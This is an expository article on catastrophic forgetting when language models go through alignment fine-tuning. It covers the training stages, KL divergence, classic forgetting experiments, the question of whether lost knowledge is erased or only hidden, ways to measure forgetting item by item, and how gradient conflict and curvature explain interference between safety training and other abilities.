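# Catastrophic forgetting of pretrained knowledge during alignment fine-tuning

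## Pretraining, alignment training and the idea of catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of something a neural network had learned, caused by training it on something else. Psychologists described it in the late 1980s in networks of about a hundred units. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show a version of it. A developer first trains such a model on an enormous body of text, from which it picks up facts, languages and skills. The developer then trains it on far less material to follow instructions, give answers that people like and refuse harmful requests. This later training, called alignment fine-tuning, can make the model worse at things it could do before.

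### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Any stretch of text can be used this way. After "Canberra is the capital of", for example, the right token is "Australia". This produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then with fragments about Florida's governor, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, fine-tuned from the same base model, names Bush, adds his dates in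 office and stops. Both models give the right name, but fine-tuning changed the text that accompanies it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pretraining objective of predicting the next token but applies it to example answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it as the first step in turning OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. One of their illustrative prompts asks for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal. An SFT example would pair that prompt with a story written by a contractor, and training would make the model more likely to produce the contractor's words.

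Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using judgements of its answers instead of example answers to copy. A training item might contain a request for five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career, several answers sampled from the model, and a person's ranking of them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers four to nine answers at a time. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer in each pair above the other. The language model then answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Answers sampled from the current model in this way are called on-policy data. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model can learn to exploit its mistakes, so the objective subtracts a penalty that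 grows as the answers become less typical of the SFT model that training started from.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a shorter method that uses no reward model or reinforcement learning. Each training example is a prompt with one preferred and one rejected answer. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's increases relative to the same ratio in a frozen reference copy of the model. Because the loss depends only on this relative change, it can fall even while both answers become less likely. The answ​ers often come from other models or from an earlier version of the same model, which makes them off-policy data.

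Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose answers a program can check, so no human judge is needed. For example, a question might be "What is 17 × 24?", with 408 stored as the key. A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of answers to one question and scores each against the group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the score as the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers are right,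 or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the question provides no training signal.

Safety training uses these same methods on different examples. An SFT example might pair a request for help breaking into a neighbour's house with a short refusal. A preference example might rank that refusal above an answer that complies. Developers usually also include helpful answers to harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, so that the model does not learn to refuse too much.

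A current model goes through several of these stages in turn. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and checkpoints are all public. The "Think" and "Instruct" versions go through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The later part of Olmo 3's base training deliberately includes instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare for these stages, so the distinction between base model and aligned model is less clear than the names suggest.

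### KL divergence

The penalty in RLHF relies on a quantity that recurs throughout research on forgetting. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities; then average those logarithms, weighting each outcome by its probability under the first distribution:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

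The result is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a base model P and a fine-tuned model Q complete the sentence "My favourite pet is a", and only three words are possible.

| Next word | Base model P | Tuned model Q | Term in KL(P‖Q) | Term in KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.60 | 0.69 | −0.084 | +0.096 |
| cat | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| ferret | 0.10 | 0.01 | +0.230 | −0.023 |
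| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.146 | 0.073 |

The base model P writes "ferret" one time in ten and "dog" the rest of the time, while the fine-tuned model Q writes "ferret" only one time in a hundred. KL(P‖Q) is about twice KL(Q‖P) in this case, because it averages over what the base model would write and so gives more weight to the drop in "ferret" than KL(Q‖P), which averages over what the tuned model writes. If the tuned model's probability of "ferret" falls further towards zero and "dog" takes up the difference, KL(P‖Q) grows without limit, while KL(Q‖P) levels off near 0.11.

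The penalty that Ouyang and colleagues used has the direction KL(Q‖P), because it averages over answers sampled from the model in training. It can therefore stay almost unchanged when an unlikely answer nearly disappears. Wolfe, in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, draws a related contrast between training methods. SFT amounts to minimizing the divergence from the example answers to the model, which heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to any answer in the data. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to minimizing the divergence from the model to an ideal high-reward distribution, which can be small even when the model gives almost no probability to many acceptable answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report in *RL's Razor* that the divergence between the tuned and base models, measured on the new task, determines how much the model forgets.

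### Catastrophic forgetting before language models

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the classic demonstration, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published in 1989. They taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it made no mistakes, and then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within five rounds of the new sums, accuracy on the old ones had fallen from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero. McCloskey and Cohen were interested in models of human memory, but people who learn a list of word pairs and then a conflicting list lose the old pairs gradually.

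On their account, the network forgot because it stored everything it learned in a single set of shared weights. Sharing weights made such networks attractive because it let them generalize from one case to the next, but it also meant that an update made for one sum changed the answer to another. The forgetting occurred when the network learned the sums in sequence. Training on all the sums mixed together avoided this, since every update then had to suit old and new sums alike.

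Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, brought the problem into the era of deep learning. Their test used images of handwritten digits. Each new task shuffled the pixels of every image in a new fixed pattern, so the network had to learn to read the digits afresh. Ordinary training on task B wrecked performance on task A. Tying every weight to its old value with equal force preserved much of task A, but then the network could not properly learn task B. Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, ties each weight according to its importance. It minimizes

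loss on B + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − aᵢ)²

where θᵢ is a weight's current value, aᵢ its value at the end of task A, Fᵢ an estimate of how much task A depends on it, and λ the overall strength of the tie. The method relies on the fact that large networks have many settings of the weights that perform equally well, so a good solution for B probably lies close to the one already found for A. With it the network learned each new shuffle and kept the old ones.

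The equal-force experiment is an example of the stability-plasticity dilemma. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, describe it as a constraint on both brains and artificial neural networks, which must be plastic enough to learn new things but stable enough to keep what they have stored.

Researchers disagree about how strict the trade-off is. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is not inherent in learning. In a test much like the addition experiment, they trained a tiny language model on adding, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1000, one after another. Each new task destroyed the model's ability to do the earlier ones. When the model first generated its own examples of the old tasks and trained on those alongside the new material, the forgetting disappeared. They also found that capacity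 limits how much a model can learn without forgetting. A small model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English, provided that a KL penalty kept its predictions stable on text it had generated itself. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little capacity left, and under the same penalty it could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English. On this view, a network forgets when nothing in its training objective protects the old material, or when it has no capacity left.

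### What is different about alignment

Alignment fine-tuning usually meets the first of those conditions. In the classical experiments, the old task is well defined, such as 17 sums or one set of images. It is about as large as the new task, and the experimenter still has the data. For a language model, the old task is everything the model learned from its pretraining text, including French grammar, organic chemistry and the plots of minor novels, and nobody has a full list of it.

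The old data are also mostly absent from the new training. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, point out that earlier work could easily mix in a fraction of the old examples, such as a tenth, whereas developers seldom release their pretraining data. Even with access, there is too much data to replay more than a small part. Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as they had RLHF data, and still covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining set. The KL penalty in RLHF does not make up for the missing data, because it compares the model with its pre-RLHF version only on answers to the alignment prompts. If none of those prompts involve organic chemistry, the penalty does not directly constrain how the model handles it.

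Alignment fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Today's sets are much bigger but still small beside pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 5.93 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining and 45 billion in all its later fine-tuning, which is less than 1% of the pretraining total. Fine-tuning data are also narrower than the web. Over 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, and in the breakdown that *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, chat logs, tool use and Python problems make up about a third of the 2.1 million SFT examples.

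Other differences should make language models less prone to forgetting. French describes work by Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington in which catastrophic interference vanished once a network had been pretrained on random samples from a highly regular domain, presumably because new items then resembled what the network already handled. Large models get this kind of pretraining on vast amounts of data. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), a study of robot-control models, cites evidence that pretraining reduces forgetting without eliminating it, and warns against generalising from small networks trained from scratch. A collapse from 100% to zero in such a network is therefore a poor guide to how much a language model forgets during alignment.

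The InstructGPT report made the milder version widely known. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But RLHF lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues treat the tax as a case of catastrophic forgetting.

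### Erased, or out of reach?

A lower score alone does not show whether information is gone from the weights (erasure) or is still there but no longer brought out by the usual prompt (loss of access). This question dates back to the start of the field. In *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) repeated the addition experiment and got the same collapse. They then retrained the network on the lost sums together with a set it had never seen, the sums involving a three. If the old sums had vanished completely, both sets should have taken equally long to learn.

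Accuracy on the old sums rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes through the data. This alone is weak evidence that the network had retained anything, since the new sums improved at a similar pace over the first five passes. But over 25 passes the network made significantly fewer errors on the old sums than on the new ones, while a control network that had learned neither set before learned both equally easily. Some trace of the "forgotten" arithmetic had therefore survived in the weights. French adds that later studies found cases of deeper loss. A language model that translates less well after RLHF could have either kind of loss, and its test score would look the same.

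## What counts as forgetting and how it is counted

Researchers call almost any drop in performance after training "forgetting", whatever the cause. Suppose a base model completes "The boiling point of ethanol is" with 78 °C, but its fine-tuned version no longer gives that figure when a user asks for it. The information may have been erased, so that nothing in the weights favours 78 over 65 or 90. The model may instead have lost access to the information when answering questions, though it still completes the original sentence correctly. Or it may be withholding the figure, which it can give but by default refuses to give, hedges about or leaves out. The cause matters because a different prompt can be enough to undo withholding, while erased information has to be learned again from training data.

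### Three test cases

A chat model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. If a grader marks the refusal as wrong, the model's score for computing knowledge falls. If the same model gives the right command when asked how to close a program that has stopped responding, it was withholding the answer. The refusal alone does not establish that, since a model can also refuse a question it could not have answered.

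Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found a different problem when they read individual outputs. When asked to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, some models trained on code replied with a number if the options contained numbers, and others put the answer inside a block of Python. If the number or the code is right, the model has become worse at following instructions, but the fact has not been erased, put out of reach or withheld. The grader still records the answer as lost knowledge.

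A more lenient grader can give a model credit for a fact it fails to use. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught models invented facts, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Their lenient grader accepted a bare statement that the metal melts below −10 °C, while their strict grader required the conclusion that the vessel would melt. When training had only repeated the fact in two fixed formats, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher than strict accuracy. Answers that passed only the lenient grader recited the fact without applying it, and the experimenter has to decide whether that counts as knowing it.

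The third case is a model that never states a fact its activations still encode. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open-weight chat models roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who a person married or which label released a record. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used a linear classifier, trained on other questions, to judge from a model's activations whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. If the classifier is really detecting the facts in the model, they have not been erased. But these cases are not clearly forgetting, because the study did not compare the chat models with their base models, and the facts may have been just as hard to bring out after pretraining.

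### Does a falling score mean destroyed knowledge?

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook, answers yes for one class of failures. Roitman separates catastrophic forgetting from the alignment tax. Catastrophic forgetting happens mainly in SFT and continued pretraining, when updates for a new task physically overwrite the weights that encoded an old one, and only retraining can reverse it. The alignment tax comes mainly from preference tuning, which leaves the knowledge in place but suppresses it, for example by making the model refuse too much. The textbook expresses the destructive case as

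θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L_B(θₜ)  ⟹  L_A(θₜ₊₁) ≫ L_A(θₜ)

where θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate, and L_A and L_B for the losses on the old and new tasks. It is true that a gradient computed on task B takes no account of task A. But the conclusion concerns only the loss on task A, and that loss also rises when the information is still in the weights and the model fails to bring it out.

Research papers also sometimes treat a drop in performance as a loss of knowledge. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes much of a model's pretraining knowledge as "erased" early in fine-tuning, on the evidence that performance on the pretraining data collapses within a few hundred steps.

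In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people only. In one arrangement of the data, recall of a group of old facts collapsed and then partly returned, although those facts never reappeared in training, so the information must have survived the collapse. They conclude that accuracy at a single point in training cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. Erasure may still happen later. Recall in their experiment eventually began a slow decline that did not reverse, and *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that internal representations deteriorate only after much longer fine-tuning.

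### Tests that tell the cases apart

The easiest test is to try another prompt. If a new wording brings out the right answer without giving it away, the information is in the weights. A failed prompt is much weaker evidence that the information is gone, because another prompt might work, and Gekhman and colleagues' results with 1,000 samples per question show that an answer can stay hidden through many attempts. Roitman also suggests testing the base model and diagnosing catastrophic forgetting if it succeeds where the fine-tuned model fails completely. That comparison establishes that fine-tuning caused the drop, but erasure, loss of access and withholding would all produce the same result.

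Putting worked examples in the prompt is a stronger version of this test. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, and the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. With four worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose to 82%.

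The scores the model assigned to its two possible answers showed why. It always scored YES above NO, but usually by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. Moving the cut-off between YES and NO, without any examples, raised accuracy to 81%. The examples had mostly shifted the cut-off too, so the model could already tell many valid conclusions from invalid ones. Worked examples are weaker evidence that a model already had a skill when they could have taught it, but they cannot teach a fact such as ethanol's boiling point unless one of them states it.

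Output probabilities can therefore reveal information that the printed answer does not. O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on twenty invented facts, one after another, and measured the probability it assigned to a plain statement of each. In 54 cases where training had used repeated statements, the model ended up failing every question about a fact, yet a median of 69% of the rise in log-probability from learning the fact remained. Some trace of the fact had clearly survived, but a model that assigns a sentence a higher probability cannot necessarily use the information in it.

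Researchers can also measure forgetting by probing the model's internal activations. The usual procedure, described in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), is to freeze the network, train a linear classifier on its activations for the old task, and compare that classifier's accuracy before and after the new training. Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, did this with an image classifier that learned ten sets of ten classes in turn. The image classifier's own accuracy on the first set fell from 54.8% to zero, while the probe's accuracy fell only from 61.6% to 46.8%. They concluded that forgetting is mainly a failure to access information the network still holds.

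That conclusion needs another baseline, the probe's accuracy before the network learned the task. A probe trains on labelled examples of the old task, so it can do fairly well using general-purpose visual features that the network would have acquired from any set of images. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) tracked a probe on the same type of network and the same image collection. The probe's accuracy soon dropped back to that baseline, so by this measure little task-specific knowledge had survived.

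A probe can also compute an answer itself instead of finding it in the model's activations. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that a probe could recover the right answer to a sum that the model got wrong, but the probe may have read the two numbers from the activations and learned to add them. A probe is also unnecessary if the model's output probabilities already contain the information. In Villuri and colleagues' test, a probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96% of the time, compared with 89% for the margin between the model's YES and NO outputs. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the gap was less than one percentage point. Gekhman and colleagues' classifier outperformed scores based on output probabilities by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

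Brief retraining gives the clearest evidence, if the retraining data do not contain the test answers. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It scored about 96%, even at the end of training on the new people. A model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero, because nobody can work out one invented person's birthday from another's. The training on new people was ordinary SFT, the setting in which Roitman expects knowledge to be destroyed.

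When the retraining data do contain the lost fact, only the speed of relearning is informative, as in Hetherington and Seidenberg's experiment with sums. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, applied that method, with better controls, to a language model. The model learned some invented facts correctly. For others, it saw the same names and possible answers without the link between them, or learned a wrong answer. After identical further training on other material, the model relearned the correctly taught facts faster than those it had seen without the link. Facts first taught with a wrong answer had no such advantage, so familiarity with the question did not explain the faster relearning.

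Relearning took about 18% fewer updates than learning facts the model had never seen. This is evidence of a trace, but most of the updates were still needed. The forgetting was also only partial, since the model still favoured the right answers before relearning began, although the saving persisted when Zhou adjusted for this.

### Counting item by item

Whatever the cause of forgetting, someone has to decide how much of it there is. The common method is to subtract one average from another. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, defines catastrophic forgetting as the fall in a model's mean score across a set of benchmarks. Harmon and colleagues object that facts are not interchangeable: remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They compare the model's answers to each question before and after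 training. With N questions,

F = (number right before and wrong after) / N

BT = (number wrong before and right after) / N

F is forgetting, and BT is backward transfer, or improvement on something the training did not target. Accuracy changes by BT − F, so a model can lose many correct answers without any change in its average accuracy if it gains as many new ones.

Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. Mean accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points, so comparing averages would have shown no forgetting.

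Some of those flips will have been luck. On a multiple-choice test, a model can guess correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards without having lost any knowledge. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks uniformly among the k options. Each lucky guess then comes with k − 1 unlucky ones on average. If accuracy is a before training and b afterwards, the share of questions the model first got right by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1). Multiplying this by the share it gets wrong afterwards gives the forgetting expected from chance, and the same reasoning in reverse gives the chance level of backward transfer:

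F_chance = [(1 − a)/(k − 1)] · (1 − b)

BT_chance = (1 − a) · [(1 − b)/(k − 1)]

F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0)

BT_true = max(BT − BT_chance, 0)

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of the questions go from right to wrong. The lucky share before training is 0.20/3, or 6.7%. Multiplying this by the error rate after training, 0.30, gives 2 points of chance flips, which leaves 8 points of forgetting. Harmon and colleagues give the result of this example as "about 6%", but their formula gives 8%.

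The first row of the table below is that example. The other rows are also invented cases with four options, and all figures are percentages of questions.

| Accuracy before → after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Chance flips each way | Corrected forgetting | Corrected backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 → 70 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 80 → 70 | 15 | 5 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| 80 → 80 | 10 | 10 | 1.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

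The model in the last row has forgotten slightly more than the one in the first, although its average has not moved.

The correction assumes that guesses before and after training are independent, but a question that was too hard before is often still too hard afterwards. If the model in the first row guesses again on every question it guessed before, three-quarters of its lucky answers (6.7% of all its answers) will turn wrong. That makes 5 points of chance flips instead of 2, and leaves only 5 points of forgetting. The correction also assumes that guesses are uniform, which is not always true. Villuri and colleagues' small model answered YES to everything. If it kept doing so after further training, none of its answers would flip, but the formula predicts that 25% would go from right to wrong by chance.

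Harmon and colleagues also calculate the most a model could forget, the share of questions it truly knew beforehand, as (ka − 1)/(k − 1), or zero if that is negative, where a is the model's initial accuracy and k is the number of answer options. At 80% accuracy with four options, the ceiling is 73.3%, so 8 points of forgetting amount to about 11% of what the model knew. They add that the model may still have some of the lost knowledge but fail to retrieve it, so even the corrected figure measures how many answers were lost without showing how many were erased.

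## How training on one thing damages another

When old and new skills share weights, a short calculation shows how much one update harms the old skills and which weights cause the harm.

### The effect of one update

A loss is a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Its gradient has one entry per weight, equal to how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step multiplies the gradient by a small learning rate η and subtracts the result from the weights. Curvature is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. If the old loss has low curvature in some weight, that weight sits in a wide, shallow valley and can shift without much effect, whereas high curvature means a narrow valley, where even a small shift raises the loss a lot.

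Write L_A for the loss on the old task, g_A and g_B for the gradients of the old and new tasks, and H_A for the table of the old loss's curvatures (the Hessian). After one step on the new task,

change in L_A ≈ −η (g_A · g_B) + ½ η² (g_Bᵀ H_A g_B)

The slope term, −η (g_A · g_B), depends on the overlap of the two gradients, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. This term lowers the old loss when the overlap is positive, which is called backward transfer, and raises it when the overlap is negative and the gradients conflict. Near a minimum of the old loss, the curvature term, ½ η² (g_Bᵀ H_A g_B), raises that loss whichever direction the step takes.

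Suppose the loss on the old skill is ½(10x² + 0.1y²), where x and y are two weights, and old training has brought both to zero, where this loss is lowest. The new task's gradient is −1 for each weight and the learning rate η is 0.1, so one step raises both weights by 0.1.

| Weight | Curvature of old loss | Change in weight | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0.1 | ½ · 10 · 0.1² = 0.05 |
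| y | 0.1 | 0.1 | ½ · 0.1 · 0.1² = 0.0005 |

The two weights moved equally far, but x accounts for 99% of the damage. An update of the same length along y alone would have raised the old loss by only 0.001, about a fiftieth as much. Elastic weight consolidation relies on this difference, using its importance estimate Fᵢ as a proxy for the old loss's curvature along each weight.

*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) uses the same expansion to bound the damage at half the largest curvature times the squared distance the weights move. In the example, the bound is 0.1, about twice the true figure. The paper applies this to models that receive safety training and then learn another task. Training on the safety dataset SaferDialogues left the model at a point of lower curvature, and the model forgot that task less than other safety tasks.

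The example also suggests that forgotten knowledge may not be erased. After the update, the old loss has a gradient of 1 in x and 0.01 in y. One step of the same size on the old task returns x to zero and removes 99% of the damage, even though y barely moves back. A steep rise in the old loss can therefore come from a small displacement that brief retraining reverses.

### When the slope matters

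The slope term was zero in the example because the loss on the old skill was at its minimum. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) drops the term on the same assumption. This is a reasonable approximation for the average pretraining loss, since pretraining reduces that loss until little slope remains.

The gradient for a single fact can be large even when the average gradient is close to zero, because large gradients from different passages can cancel. If one passage has a gradient of +3 in some weight and another has −3, raising the weight by 0.1 raises the loss on the first by about 0.3 and lowers it on the second by the same amount, so the average does not change. A fact that appears in few documents also has little influence on the average, so its own gradient can still be large when pretraining ends.

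Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured both terms in small image classifiers that learned one pair of classes and then another. When a network had learned the old task well, averaging 97–99% accuracy, the old task's gradient was only 2–7% as large as the new task's. Twenty steps into the new task, the slope term made up 10–35% of the combined size of the two terms. In a network that had reached only 78% on its old tasks, the old gradient was 38–94% as large as the new one, and the slope term's share was higher, at 23–57%. These networks had fewer than 300,000 weights, so the percentages may not hold for language models. But a language model has learned some facts thoroughly and others only partly, and the slope term should affect the partly learned facts more.

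### Why updates hit the sensitive weights

A large network has very few directions of high curvature, and a random change to its weights would almost entirely miss them, but training on a new task does not. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that nearly 10% of the new task's update, by squared length, lay along the 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature for the old task. This made the damage about a thousand times greater than that from a random change of the same size. The curvature term tracked the early rise in the old task's loss, while the slope term captured little of it and sometimes predicted an improvement.

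Similar data cannot fully explain the match between the new task's gradient and the directions where the old skill is most sensitive, because the match persisted when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. Peng and colleagues trace it to the weights left by the old training, which amplify a few directions much more than the rest. A layer's gradient combines the signal from earlier layers with the error signal from later ones, and both pass through these weights, so the new gradient is concentrated in those sensitive directions. Their derivation covers simplified networks without nonlinearities, where the effect appears in any network with more than one layer.

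Language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters show a similar contrast between random and harmful directions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights and tested knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Scores stayed the same up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed. In the most harmful direction they could find, scores collapsed at the smallest distance tested. Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version affected scores much like random noise, while scores fell sooner in the direction produced by fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers.

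The flat region appears only when answers are scored as right or wrong. The model's probabilities for those answers change smoothly throughout, so the loss on a fact can rise for some time before the model gets it wrong.

### Many small steps

Reducing the step size alone does not prevent damage, because the slope term is zero only at the start. The curvature term contains η², so cutting the step size to a tenth cuts that term to a hundredth for each step, or a tenth in total over ten steps. But once x has moved off its minimum, the slope term adds damage with every further step in the same direction.

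In the example, ten steps of 0.01 move x to the same place as one step of 0.1. The first step raises the old loss by 0.0005 and the tenth by 0.0095, and all ten together raise it by 0.05, the same as the single large step. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) accordingly applies the expansion to the net displacement, however many steps produced it, provided the weights stay close enough to their starting point for the approximation to hold. If training continues until the model has learned the same new material, a lower learning rate helps only if it leads the weights along a different path or reduces the noise from estimating gradients on small random batches.

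*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes from every safety update whatever conflicts with the current reasoning gradient, so the slope term never accumulates. The paper bounds the loss of reasoning ability during safety training by a sum of squared learning rates, each multiplied by the squared length of that step's update direction. Covering the same distance in more, smaller steps reduces this sum. This appears to contradict the point above, but the result depends on the correction to each update, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

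### Do safety and general ability conflict?

The expansion suggests a direct test, which is to compute the gradients of a safety loss and of a loss on some other ability and check whether their overlap is negative. Two studies did this for models being fine-tuned on a user's task with methods meant to keep them safe. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports a negative overlap in a large fraction of training steps. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), the overlap stayed negative throughout when a quarter of the user's data was harmful. Some conflict is unsurprising there because the harmful examples teach what safety training discourages, so it is weak evidence about whether safety training conflicts with unrelated abilities such as chemistry or French.

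The size of an overlap is also hard to interpret, because an overlap near zero does not rule out a real conflict. Researchers usually report the cosine, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, −1 for opposite gradients and 0 for perpendicular ones. With a billion weights, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.00003 in size. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found cosines of about 0.006 between training gradients and the direction back to the pretrained weights, even where the two were significantly related.

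In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for conflict between safety training and general ability by changing the safety gradients during training. They represented general ability by only two directions in weight space, the gradient on 200 helpful answers from the UltraFeedback dataset and the gradient on 200 truthful answers from HaluEval. These gradients shift as the weights change, so the researchers recomputed them every 30 steps during SFT and every 5 during DPO. They subtracted from each safety gradient the part that lay along either direction. They don't report how large that part was, so their evidence for conflict is the effect of removing it.

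The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT on 10,000 safety examples with refusals as the target answers. SimpleQA tests short factual questions, IFEval tests instruction following, and StrongReject measures the model's resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards. Higher is better in each column.

| Training | SimpleQA | IFEval | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety SFT | 3.3 | 64.3 | 44.8 |
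| Ordinary safety SFT | 0.8 | 57.3 | 90.5 |
| Helpfulness direction removed | 1.2 | 58.0 | 91.6 |
| Truthfulness direction removed | 3.7 | 62.9 | 86.1 |
| Both removed | 3.6 | 63.0 | 87.4 |
| Both removed, never recomputed | 1.0 | 58.0 | 89.0 |
| Mathematics direction removed | 3.4 | 60.6 | 91.2 |

Removing two directions out of billions prevented the loss on SimpleQA and most of the loss on IFEval. StrongReject fell by three points, but the last row suggests that the correction did more than weaken safety training. When the researchers used only 200 school mathematics problems to find the direction, SimpleQA recovered with no loss on StrongReject.

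That row also suggests that the protected direction probably does not store individual facts, since school mathematics problems do not teach the obscure facts that SimpleQA tests. The direction may instead control something more general, such as how readily the model commits to a definite answer, which training on refusals would discourage. If so, much of the drop would come from the model declining to give answers it still knows. The experiment cannot confirm this because the paper does not separate refusals on SimpleQA from wrong answers. The paper also reports no error bars, and the model knew few of the answers to begin with.

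Gradient conflict does not account for every loss. Sun, Liu and colleagues gave safety training to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had solved 66 of 166 programming problems. Afterwards, it solved 54 without their correction for gradient conflict and 56 with it. The correction did remove the loss on a set of mathematics problems, where the model scored 92.8% before training, 90.6% after training without the correction and 93.1% with it. Either curvature caused the remaining damage to programming, or the reasoning examples used to detect conflict did not represent what the programming test required.

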